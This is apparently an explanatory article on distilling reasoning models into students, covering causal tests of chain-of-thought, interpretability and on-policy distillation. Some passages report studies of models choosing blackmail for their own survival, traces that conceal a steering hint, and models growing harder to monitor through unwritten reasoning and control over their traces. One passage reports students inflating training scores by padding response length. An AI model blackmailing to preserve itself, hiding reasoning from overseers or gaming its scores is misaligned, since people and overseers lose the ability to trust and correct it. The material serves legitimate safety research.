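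A student's activations may even contain information about its errors that it doesn't use. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used a simple classifier to detect faulty reasoning from the internal activations of R1's 7-billion-parameter student. Given one faulty trace and one sound one, the classifier would pick out the faulty one about 85% of the time, although the text gave no sign of the problem. This student, at least, may detect errors but fail to respond by writing "Wait".

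## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

If a model can hold information about an error without writing it down, it may also arrive at an answer early and then write reasoning that has no effect on it. A model that works out its answer in the trace can produce the same text, so reading the trace won't show whether the answer depended on it. Researchers therefore intervene on the trained model by replacing its reasoning with unrelated reasoning, or by putting a misleading hint in the question, and see whether the answer changes.

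### Changing one part at a time

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) divides a reasoning model's work into four variables. The instruction $Z$ is the question plus anything added to it. The thinking $T$ is the long exploratory text that the model writes first, which many products hide from users. The visible steps $X$ are the shorter worked solution that follows, and $Y$ is the answer. Ordinary chat models have no $T$. Any part of the text could influence everything after it, so the experiments test which parts actually influence the answer.

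The researchers changed one variable and kept the others fixed. They replaced the thinking or the visible steps with randomized reasoning, and they altered the instruction by adding a sentence like "I think the answer is 12", where 12 is wrong. For the visible steps, the average treatment effect is the resulting change in accuracy:

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z,T,do(X)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z,T]$$

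A model that falls from 90% to zero has a larger effect than one that falls from 70% to zero, though both have lost everything. To make models comparable, Fu and colleagues divide by the largest effect possible:

$$\text{R-ATE}=\frac{|\text{ATE}|}{\text{largest possible }|\text{ATE}|}$$

They call this the relative average treatment effect, and they count any rise in accuracy as zero. On the addition of nine-digit numbers, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 0.996. With random visible steps it fell to 0.278, so the relative effect is $(0.996-0.278)/0.996$, or 72.1%. With random thinking it was 0.994, an effect of 0.2%. Here are R1's accuracies on three of the six tasks:

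| | Addition | Multiplication | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.962 |
| Random thinking | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.956 |
| Random visible steps | 0.278 | 0.652 | 0.858 |
| Wrong answer suggested in the question | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.960 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the variable causes the answer if a drop is statistically significant, which gives four possible patterns. For reasoning models, an effect of either the thinking or the visible steps counts as an effect of the reasoning.

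| Pattern | Reasoning affects the answer | Suggestion affects the answer | Interpretation by Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain (the ideal) | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The model explains an answer it already had |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
| Isolation | No | No | The model recalls a memorized answer |

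The experiment behind the figure of 0.994 kept the visible steps fixed, so it measured only the direct influence of R1's thinking on the answer. Normally the thinking also affects the answer by shaping the steps, so the figure doesn't show that the thinking was useless. Nor does the small loss on MATH500 with random steps show that R1 hardly needed to reason, because the intact thinking probably still contained the solution. The researchers changed one part at a time, so R1 always had an undamaged account of the problem to draw on. It usually recovered on MATH500 but still got most addition problems wrong.

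GPT-4 solved 94.6% of the word problems in GSM8K with its own reasoning steps and 93.2% with random ones. It may have memorized the answers, but a model that can do short calculations internally would also show this isolation pattern.

### Students and models trained by reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues ran the tests on three students that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. For comparison they used R1 itself, QwQ-32B, which its developers trained mainly by reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The last column adds up the causal-chain and full-connection tasks:

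| Model | Main training | Tasks with the ideal pattern | Tasks where reasoning affected the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 6 |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | Distillation | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 6 |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | Distillation | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 6 |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | Distillation | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mixed, with reinforcement learning | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 |
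| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 6 |

They conclude that distillation makes a model more accurate without improving its causal pattern, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves both. But the last column shows that the distilled models' answers depended on their reasoning about as often as the reinforcement-learned models' answers did. The distilled models mostly missed the ideal pattern because a wrong suggestion in the question also lowered their accuracy.

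Those effects were small. For the 32-billion-parameter student, the suggestion had a relative effect of 2.3% on multiplication and 6.1% and 2.6% on two logic tests, and all three tasks lost the ideal label. Addition kept the label despite an effect of 2.2%, because that drop was not significant. R1 lost the label on addition with an effect of only 1.8%. Averaged over the six tasks, the effect was 5.3% for the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 2.5% for the student, which started from the same base model, and about 0.7% for R1. By this measure, the student was less suggestible than the chat model, although both have three ideal tasks. R1 was the least suggestible, but it is also far larger.

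Fu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a 3-billion-parameter chat model further with reinforcement learning. The number of ideal tasks rose from one to four. The average effect of random steps fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%, so the model's answers hadn't become more dependent on its reasoning. The extra ideal tasks came from a weaker response to the suggestion, whose average effect fell from 7.5% to 5.5%, though on addition that effect rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

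Their evidence from irrelevant numbers bears more directly on causal confusion. They added one or two useless conditions to each MATH500 problem, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a question about a function of $x$, and measured what share of its original accuracy each model lost. They then trained one 3-billion-parameter base model on the same set of problems in two ways, by distillation and by reinforcement learning. The distilled version scored higher on the original problems, but the reinforcement learning version scored higher on the altered ones.

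In ordinary exercises, nearly every number in the question matters, so a number's presence correlates with the teacher's use of it but isn't the reason for it. A student that learned to use every number it sees would do well until someone added an irrelevant one. That fits the definition of causal confusion, but the comparison covers only one pair of models and leaves out the teacher, which may be distracted too. The 3-billion-parameter chat model lost about 39% of its accuracy to this kind of distraction before reinforcement learning and about 17% afterwards, so distillation isn't needed to produce the weakness.

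A different kind of test suggests that students rely on their traces more than other models do. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions on common sense, law-school logic and science, and asked for an answer before and after reasoning. R1's students changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the students' changes corrected a mistake.

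Some of this difference probably comes from poor first guesses. DeepSeek trained the students to answer only after a long trace, and they were much less certain of the answer before writing one. A student that guessed blindly among four options and then reasoned would change its answer 75% of the time. The instruction-tuned models often ended up just as accurate, so they didn't need the written reasoning on questions like these, but the students apparently did. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the students had learned only what reasoning looks like.

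### What these edits can measure

Random steps are unlike anything a model would write, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect the strangeness of the text, as with planted errors. A model might also ignore the strange text and so appear not to depend on its reasoning, even if it normally does.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found good evidence in *Thought Branches* that models can ignore text they wouldn't have written. They gave reasoning models a scenario in which they could blackmail someone, and inserted sentences into the models' reasoning that expressed ideas such as doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or took from other traces hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. The researchers also had each model continue its own reasoning many times and kept continuations that expressed the same idea. These changed the decision much more,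 and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The inserted sentences had no effect on the lines that followed in about a quarter of cases, compared with 11% for sentences the model generated itself.

So if random text has only a small effect on a model's answers, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use its reasoning. R1's collapse on addition is a large effect, and interpreting it would require a control edit in which the steps look equally odd but keep the correct intermediate results.

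A model that notices its steps are nonsense and redoes the sum will also get the right answer, so the test will wrongly count it as ignoring its steps. *CRoS* (2026) illustrates this problem with a common measure that plants a mistake in a trace and checks whether the answer changes. Models trained to score well on this measure corrected themselves less and explored less. The experimenters also inserted a sentence that gave away the answer into a trace, leaving its reasoning unchanged. Depending on where they put the sentence, the score on the planted-mistake measure ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and the score on another measure, which cuts the trace short and asks for an answer, ranged from 0.25 to 0.68.

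The misleading suggestion has the opposite weakness. A remark that the answer is 12 is unlikely to change a model's answer when a correct solution is already on the page. Even if the answer stays the same, the model may be taking a shortcut from the question to the answer, because the rest of the question is unchanged. A stronger test would change the question and leave the steps alone. Suppose the steps for 348 + 275 arrive at 623. If we change the question to 358 + 275, a model that relies on the steps will still answer 623, and one that takes a shortcut will answer 633.

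An answer can depend on a trace whose reasoning is wrong, so none of these tests shows whether the reasoning is correct. In the maze experiments, reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the validity of the traces. Fu and colleagues call a causal chain faithful reasoning, but they have shown only that damaging the text makes the answer worse.

### What distillation changes inside a student

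Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, also looked for signs of the teacher's reasoning inside the student's network by comparing which sentences of a trace the two models attend to. Language models use attention to draw on earlier text when computing the next token. Attention consists of many separate units called heads, some of which repeatedly focus on the same few sentences, often from much earlier in the text. The researchers found these heads in each model and scored every sentence by how much attention it received through them from later parts of the trace.

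The teacher was R1's 7-billion-parameter student, and the new student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both models read 128 of the teacher's traces for each set of questions:

| | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation over all sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of the five top sentences | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

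The overlap is the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap of 0.33 means the models shared about two and a half of their top five sentences, and 0.41 means they shared about three. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's important sentences. Distillation does move the student toward the teacher, but most of the agreement was already there, presumably because some sentences matter to any competent model. Training on any text in the teacher's style might also have produced the increase, and a comparison with a student trained on shuffled traces would help test this.

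They then deleted the high-scoring sentences from the training traces, starting with those that stated a plan, expressed uncertainty or checked the work. Students learned less from the edited traces across several teacher-student pairs. Li and colleagues had removed only the reflection words, which did little harm. Deleting whole sentences may do more harm because it also removes the plan or the decision to check.

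Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for features, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to something recognizable. They trained a program to describe the activations of a base model and its distilled version with one shared set of 32,768 features. Most features were common to both models. Among those specific to the distilled models, some were active in passages expressing self-doubt and others in passages checking a calculation.

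To test whether such features affect the output, Baek and Tegmark switched off those active on words like "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". The distilled models then gave those words much lower scores, while the base models' scores hardly changed. The researchers also strengthened individual features. Strengthening one made a distilled model reason at great length about 5 − 1 and check its answer several times, while strengthening another made it find the next number in 16, 32, 48 with far less hesitation.

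Distilled models therefore have internal mechanisms for reflecting, and these affect what they write. This doesn't show that the models reflect for good reasons. The researchers picked the features by the words they accompany and then measured the scores of those same words, so a feature that merely triggers "Wait" would pass this test. The student that kept rechecking 5 − 1 was reflecting even though it had nothing to correct. A better test would plant errors, as Kou and colleagues did, and check whether the feature responds to them and whether switching it off makes the student miss more of them.

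In November 2026, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, looked for the same habits in the students' weights. They made a series of teachers by blending a reasoning model, with weights $\theta_R$, and a short-answer model, with weights $\theta_I$:

$$\theta_T(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_R+\lambda\,\theta_I$$

As $\lambda$ rises, the teacher writes shorter solutions and at some point stops thinking at length before it answers. The researchers used three such pairs of models and trained three students of about 1 billion parameters or less on each blend. Each student learned only through a small add-on that changes each layer in 16 directions. Students whose teachers still thought at length shared five to eight of these directions, which the other students largely lacked.

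Removing the shared directions turned the thinking style off. These are averages over all nine combinations of teacher pair and student, on problems from MATH500:

| | Reflection words per 1,000 words | Tokens per response | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9 |
| Trained on the reasoning model's traces | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9 |
| Same student, shared directions removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7 |

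When the researchers added the shared directions at double strength to students of the short-answer teacher, the students' responses began to show hesitation but rarely included a finished solution. With two of the three pairs, only about one response in 1,000 was complete.

Training halved the student's accuracy, and removing the teacher's style restored most of it. This is weak evidence that the student stored only style, because these students had learned little mathematics from the traces. In two of the three pairs, removing the directions returned the student to nearly its accuracy before training, and Kim, Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may simply hold most of what the teacher added. In some combinations, removing random directions from the same add-on worked almost as well. It is still unknown whether a student that gained from distillation also keeps style and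 inferences separate.

### Supervising a model by reading its traces

People, and increasingly other AI models, also read traces for signs that a system is about to do something harmful or unauthorized. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes readable reasoning as a boon for safety researchers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes the system's actions and outputs in that evidence.

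The results on distilled students are reassuring in one respect, because a supervisor has something to read if a student can't reach its answer without writing. But a trace can influence the answer and still leave out what influenced the trace. Macar and colleagues showed this with R1's 14-billion-parameter student. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong option. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they copied the opening of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the student finish it 100 times.

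The student gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was copied. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Each step looked acceptable enough that the student didn't reject it, even without the hint. The student also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint, much as models reconsider less when they have the solution in their prompt. A supervisor who reads such a trace sees the reasoning that led to the answer but can't tell that a hint steered it.

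Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw something similar in smaller models distilled from R1, whose confidence in the hinted answer often grew over a trace that never acknowledged the hint. By contrast, QwQ-32B sometimes acknowledged the hint on hard science questions, but it had been confident in the hinted answer from the start, so its reasoning had little effect on the answer.

The tone of a trace is also an unreliable guide, in this case because students copy it. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* found that cautious wording in a distilled medical model still helped to pick out the weaker steps within a trace, but did not reflect the overall drop in factual reliability after distillation. A reader who had learned from traces written before distillation how much caution to expect from an unreliable step would trust the new ones too much. Alarming sentences can mislead as well. In the blackmail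 scenario, models wrote lines like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", but removing that content barely changed what they did. Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more.

Traces are also becoming less informative in the most capable models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to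 problems that would take about six. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that requires long reasoning.

Models are also gaining more control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the lack of control as a safeguard, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request will struggle to hide anything in it. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. Distillation on traces is training on model-generated data, so it may affect how far a supervisor can trust a student's text, even when the student's answers depend on that text. OpenAI cautions that control over the text is an imperfect proxy for how hard a model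 is to monitor.

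## Asking the teacher about the student's own steps

Most of the students in these experiments learned from text that someone else wrote, so they never saw how the teacher would respond to their own mistakes. One remedy is to let the student act first and then ask the teacher what it would have done in each situation the student reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

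1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2 the learner stays in control, so it gets into bad states and the expert only records how to recover from them. In early rounds, developers can also let the expert take control part of the time, because the learner may otherwise spend its runs in states that a better policy would never reach.

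In a kart-racing game on a track with open edges, cloned policies kept falling off, and more laps of human driving didn't help because the laps were too similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's policies ran into obstacles in early rounds, the expert supplied the correct action for those positions, and the policies learned to get free. They covered about 3,000 units per stage, and the stages averaged a little over 4,200 units in length.

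Mario's policy also received its last six actions as input, which can make a cloned policy repeat its previous actions. Ross and colleagues didn't test for this copying, so states missing from the training data may explain the whole failure.

### How fast errors add up

Ross and colleagues compare the quadratic worst case for cloning with a guarantee for DAgger. Write $J$ for the expected total cost over $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ for the cloned policy's error rate on the expert's states. Then

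$$J(\text{clone})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon$$

$$J(\text{DAgger})\le J(\text{expert})+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy on all the states the learners visited over $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The last term doesn't grow with $T$.

Suppose both error rates are 0.1% and $u$ is 5. Over 100 steps, the clone's bound is 10 extra units of cost, and DAgger's is 0.5 plus the constant. Over 200 steps, the clone's bound rises to 40, and DAgger's to 1 plus the constant. DAgger's advantage depends on $u$, which is small when the expert can recover quickly, as when a driver takes over a car that has drifted within its lane and straightens it in a few steps. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can't recover, so $u$ is as large as the number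 of steps left and DAgger's bound is quadratic too. The two error rates may also differ, because the states a learner reaches are more varied than an expert's and can be harder to fit.

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic bound as the main argument against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it is often too pessimistic. They analyze cloning with the usual logarithmic loss and count errors by whole trajectories instead of single steps. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they prove with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

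$$J(\text{clone})-J(\text{expert})\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $R$ is the largest possible total cost. (They state it in terms of reward.) If every step can cost something, $R$ equals $T$, and the bound grows linearly as long as $|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with $T$. That is typical when one network chooses the action at every step.

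The proof relies on the learner and the expert visiting the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is driving. Suppose a clone would disagree with the expert at some point in 2% of 100-step drives. Even if every disagreement ruins the whole drive, the clone loses at most two steps per drive on average. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no method that queries the expert can do better for every class of policies.

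Distillation on traces breaks two of the proof's conditions. First, the expert must always act the same way in the same state, which a teacher that samples its tokens doesn't do. For such experts, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Second, the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, which a 1-billion-parameter student can't do for a much larger teacher. Depending on how one measures the mismatch, the quadratic growth can return here too. In experiments on a walking robot and an Atari game, the clones did no worse on longer tasks. Small language models that had to close a series of brackets in the right order did worse as the series got longer, which Foster and colleagues attribute to longer series requiring a larger network.

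They also describe a case where asking the expert helps for a different reason. Suppose the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but any bad first move is easy to correct. A learner that only imitates the expert has to learn the hard move, whereas one that can query the expert only has to learn the correction. Similarly, a small student might never match its teacher's choice of method but still learn to notice when a method has failed.

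### When new states expose a bad cue

Nuisance features don't appear in any of these bounds, but the states the learner itself reaches can expose them. In the earlier example of a car at a traffic light, which is red for 40 steps and green for 60, copying the last action gets 98 of 99 predictions right. A clone that follows this rule brakes for all 100 steps, and the expert labels the last 60 of them "throttle". Over both runs, the copying rule gets only 137 of 198 predictions right, while a policy that uses the light but misreads it 2% of the time gets about 194, so validation would now favor the policy that uses the light.

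This works because the clone's behavior separated the cue from the cause. The apprentice gardener who wears a hat every day would also unlearn his bad rule if he asked each morning whether to water, since he would wear the hat on 100 days and the gardener would say yes on only 40. If he wore the hat only on hot days, as she does, it would still predict her answers well and he would keep the rule. The rule would do no harm until something else broke the link between the hat and watering, such as a cool, dry summer. DAgger therefore corrects reliance on cues that the learner's own behavior makes unreliable, but not on cues that fail only when the task changes.

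DAgger also doesn't help much when the expert's answer depends on something the learner can never find out, like the hidden random bit in *PAST*. It can also miss informative states. Foster and colleagues construct a task in which visiting one state would reveal which of two policies the expert follows. Neither the expert nor a learner trained with DAgger ever visits that state, so DAgger does no better than cloning. A learner that deliberately went there would need only a few attempts. DAgger can also require a great many answers from the expert, which is one reason to choose the questions more carefully.

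### Scoring what the student writes

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, brought the idea to language models and credit imitation methods like DAgger for it. The student writes a response, and the teacher reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then reduces the distance $D$ between the two sets of probabilities:

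$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. The main change from training on fixed traces is that the student generates the prefixes $y_{<t}$. Unlike a human driver, who gives a single action, the teacher gives a probability for every possible token. It can also score a whole response without generating one itself.

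There are two common choices for $D$. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$, penalizes a student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher considers likely. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two models, so it penalizes a student for favoring tokens the teacher considers unlikely. In many recent versions, training uses only the token $y_t$ that the student actually wrote, and gives it the score

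$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})$$

If the student gave its token 60% and the teacher gives it 15%, the score is about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues tested students of 77 million to 800 million parameters with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. Training the students on their own text improved them 1.9 times as much as standard distillation methods did on arithmetic problems, and 2.1 times as much on summarization. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a standard part of language-model training by 2026. *DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) cites the DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 technical reports among the work on the method. Self-distillation with the solution in view uses the same kind of loss.

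Tiwari and colleagues also compare it with training on fixed teacher traces. Their teacher was Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off. These are average percentages of correct attempts on five mathematics and three programming benchmarks:

| Training | Mathematics, 0.6B student | Mathematics, 1.7B student | Code, 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 19.1 | 38.2 |
| Fixed teacher traces | 7.7 | 15.0 | 37.6 |
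| On-policy, forward KL | 9.2 | 15.2 | 36.2 |
| On-policy, reverse KL | 12.0 | 19.3 | 43.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.2 | 21.4 | 43.4 |

With the reverse divergence, on-policy distillation beat fixed traces everywhere. But with the forward divergence, the larger student did about as badly as it did with fixed traces, even though it learned from its own text. So the student's own prefixes can't explain the whole advantage, and the choice of divergence seems to matter at least as much. In mathematics, the larger student's advantage with the reverse divergence came mostly from avoiding the damage that fixed traces did. On science questions, which weren't in the training, the reverse divergence raised the larger student's score from 27.5% to 36.7%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 14.3%. Tiwari and colleagues don't report a science score for fixed traces.

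Whether on-policy distillation removes a nuisance feature depends on what the student can detect. The invented student from earlier can't recognize errors and writes "Wait" mostly after long steps, because half the long steps in its training data were wrong. Suppose we train it on-policy, with the forward loss, on new problems where one step in five is wrong, whatever its length. The teacher favors "Wait" equally often after long and short steps, so the student stops relying on length, but it still can't tell which steps are wrong. If we train it on the old problems instead, half its long steps are still wrong, so it keeps relying on length.

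### When the teacher agrees with a wrong trace

DAgger assumes that the expert gives a useful answer in any state the learner reaches. Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, examined how well that holds for a Qwen3-8B student and a Qwen3-32B teacher. The student wrote 1,024 responses to mathematics problems, four per problem, and a program checked the final answers. For each token, Ma took the log-ratio $r_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t)-\log\pi_T(y_t)$ and computed

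$$d_t=e^{-r_t}-1+r_t$$

which is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. A token counts as agreement if $d_t$ is at most 0.15. That is fairly loose, since a token that the student gave 90% and the teacher 50% still qualifies.

Crossing agreement with the final answer gives four groups. These are their shares of all tokens, in percent:

| Models on this token | Final answer | Ma's name | All problems | Problems the teacher always solved |
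|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Correct | Safe imitation | 24.58 | 79.43 |
| Disagree | Correct | Productive divergence | 1.61 | 4.66 |
| Agree | Wrong | Agreement-on-failure | 67.84 | 14.76 |
| Disagree | Wrong | Harmful divergence | 5.96 | 1.16 |

The teacher roughly agreed with about two-thirds of all tokens, even though the response ended in a wrong answer. The share was almost the same for a Qwen2.5 pair, at 67.68%. Ma also varied the threshold in smaller reruns and found shares between 69% and 75%.

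Ma's number is almost exactly what we would expect if agreement had nothing to do with the outcome. The student got only 36% of its answers right and its wrong responses were longer, so 73.8% of the tokens belonged to wrong responses. The models agreed on 92.4% of all tokens, so if agreement and outcome were independent, 68.2% of tokens would be ones the models agreed on in wrong responses. This near-independence is the more important result. Of the tokens on which the models agreed, 26.6% came from correct responses, compared with 21.3% of those on which they disagreed.

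The teacher got only 38% of its own attempts right, not much better than the student, so it might have missed the errors because it couldn't solve the problems. To check this, Ma had the teacher attempt each problem four times and repeated the measurement on the 1,033 problems it solved every time. The student got 87% of these right, and agreement-on-failure fell to 14.76% of tokens because there were fewer wrong responses. Within wrong responses, the teacher agreed with about 93% of the tokens, compared with 92% before, so it wasn't noticeably more likely to disagree with a failing attempt when it could solve the problem.

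Most of this agreement is reasonable. Suppose a student sets up a problem correctly, writes 7 × 8 = 54, and then carries out four more steps without further mistakes. With 54 in the prefix, the teacher's most likely next line uses it. The teacher's predictions may differ from the student's steps at the 54 itself, but they will match nearly everything before and after.

That is also why agreement and the final outcome aren't enough to locate the error. A training rule that uses only these two weights each token by some function $f(d_t,z)$, where $z$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the correct setup and the useless last step both have close agreement and $z=0$, so any such rule treats them alike. Looking only at tokens where the models disagree doesn't solve the problem, because a student can also disagree with its teacher by choosing different notation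 or another valid method.

Ma then trained students on all responses, only on correct ones, or on correct ones with an added term that favored correct over wrong responses to the same problem. Final accuracy was 76.2%, 75.2% and 77.0%, respectively, and agreement-on-failure was 28.3%, 27.5% and 33.4%. Two runs per method are too few to read much into the differences in accuracy, and no method clearly reduced the agreement. Ma suggests, but didn't test, three kinds of information that could help: labels for individual steps, continuations by the teacher from different points in the student's response, and a comparison that finds where a right and a wrong attempt diverge.

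When the teacher and student agree on a token, the score $A_t$ is close to zero and the token changes the student little, so it would be wrong to conclude that two-thirds of the training signal teaches errors. The main problem is that the teacher offers few corrections in the responses that need them.

### What the teacher's disagreement measures

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the overall amount of disagreement shows which responses are wrong. They measured the average disagreement per token between a 1.7-billion-parameter student and its 8-billion-parameter teacher. On MATH500, it was 0.150 for correct responses and 0.148 for wrong ones. A randomly chosen wrong response had more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct one 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure was 49% on a second set of mathematics problems and 60% on programming problems. The largest disagreements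 were often on ordinary words or variable names.

So some of the corrections in on-policy distillation are to phrasing, and the method can pass on a teacher's surface features just as training on fixed traces does. To address this, Tiwari and colleagues add distillation to ordinary reinforcement learning but use the teacher only for responses that fail, with more weight on problems where most of the student's attempts fail. For the larger student, the share of successful attempts rose from 43.4% to 45.2% in programming and fell from 21.4% to 21.1% in mathematics, though the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 35.2% to 39.1%.

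A teacher can also harm the student's training. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model with each of four teachers: Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and versions of both trained further with reinforcement learning. The strongest teacher, the 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on the 2025 AIME. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning produced the best student.

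To explain this, they define informativeness as the teacher's average score $A_t$ on correct responses minus its average on wrong ones. For the most accurate teacher it was negative throughout, meaning that this teacher scored the student's correct responses lower than its wrong ones on average. For the teacher that taught best, it started below zero and later rose above it. Four teachers are too few to establish a rule, but these results show that a teacher's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well it teaches.

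The two teachers without the additional reinforcement learning had informativeness close to zero, yet their students improved quickly on MATH500 before leveling off. A teacher can evidently help without distinguishing right responses from wrong ones, perhaps because its feedback on single tokens is useful on average. The chance-level result of Tiwari and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence against the method. Wang, Wang and colleagues think the method mainly helps a student find solutions it could already reach. When they allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model did nearly as well as the trained ones.

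They also found that a student can improve its score by changing only the length of its responses. If a wrong solution has a total score of −40 over 200 tokens, its average is −0.2. Adding 800 filler tokens that each score about 0 brings the average to −0.04. Some students wrote longer and longer responses until they hit the limit, while others learned to write a safe opening and stop. In both cases the average score rose as accuracy fell. Limiting extreme scores prevented this. The failure came from a flaw in the training objective, not from the student misreading its teacher, so it isn't causal confusion. But it shows that a student trained on its own text can still learn the form of reasoning without learning to make the inferences.

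### Continuing from each other's text

A teacher's advice also gets worse as the student's text gets longer. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher took over from a 0.6-billion-parameter student at different points in its responses. When the teacher took over early, it often still reached the right answer, but its accuracy dropped quickly toward the student's when it took over later. In DAgger's terms, $u$ is large, because even the expert can't recover from many of the states the learner reaches. Training on the teacher's scores for the first 30% of each response worked about as well as training on its scores for the whole response, while training on the last 30% taught the student almost nothing.

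Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, try to avoid having the teacher continue from bad prefixes. In their method, MOTAB, the student writes step by step while the teacher rates how likely each step is. Each rating must stay above a limit, which is looser where the teacher's own predictions are uncertain. When a step falls below the limit, MOTAB looks back for the sharpest drop in the ratings, returns to the last acceptable step before it, and has the teacher continue from there. The training text keeps the student's failed steps, followed by a transition and the teacher's continuation, so the student is trained on examples of going wrong and recovering. Reasoning scores improved by about 3% on average.

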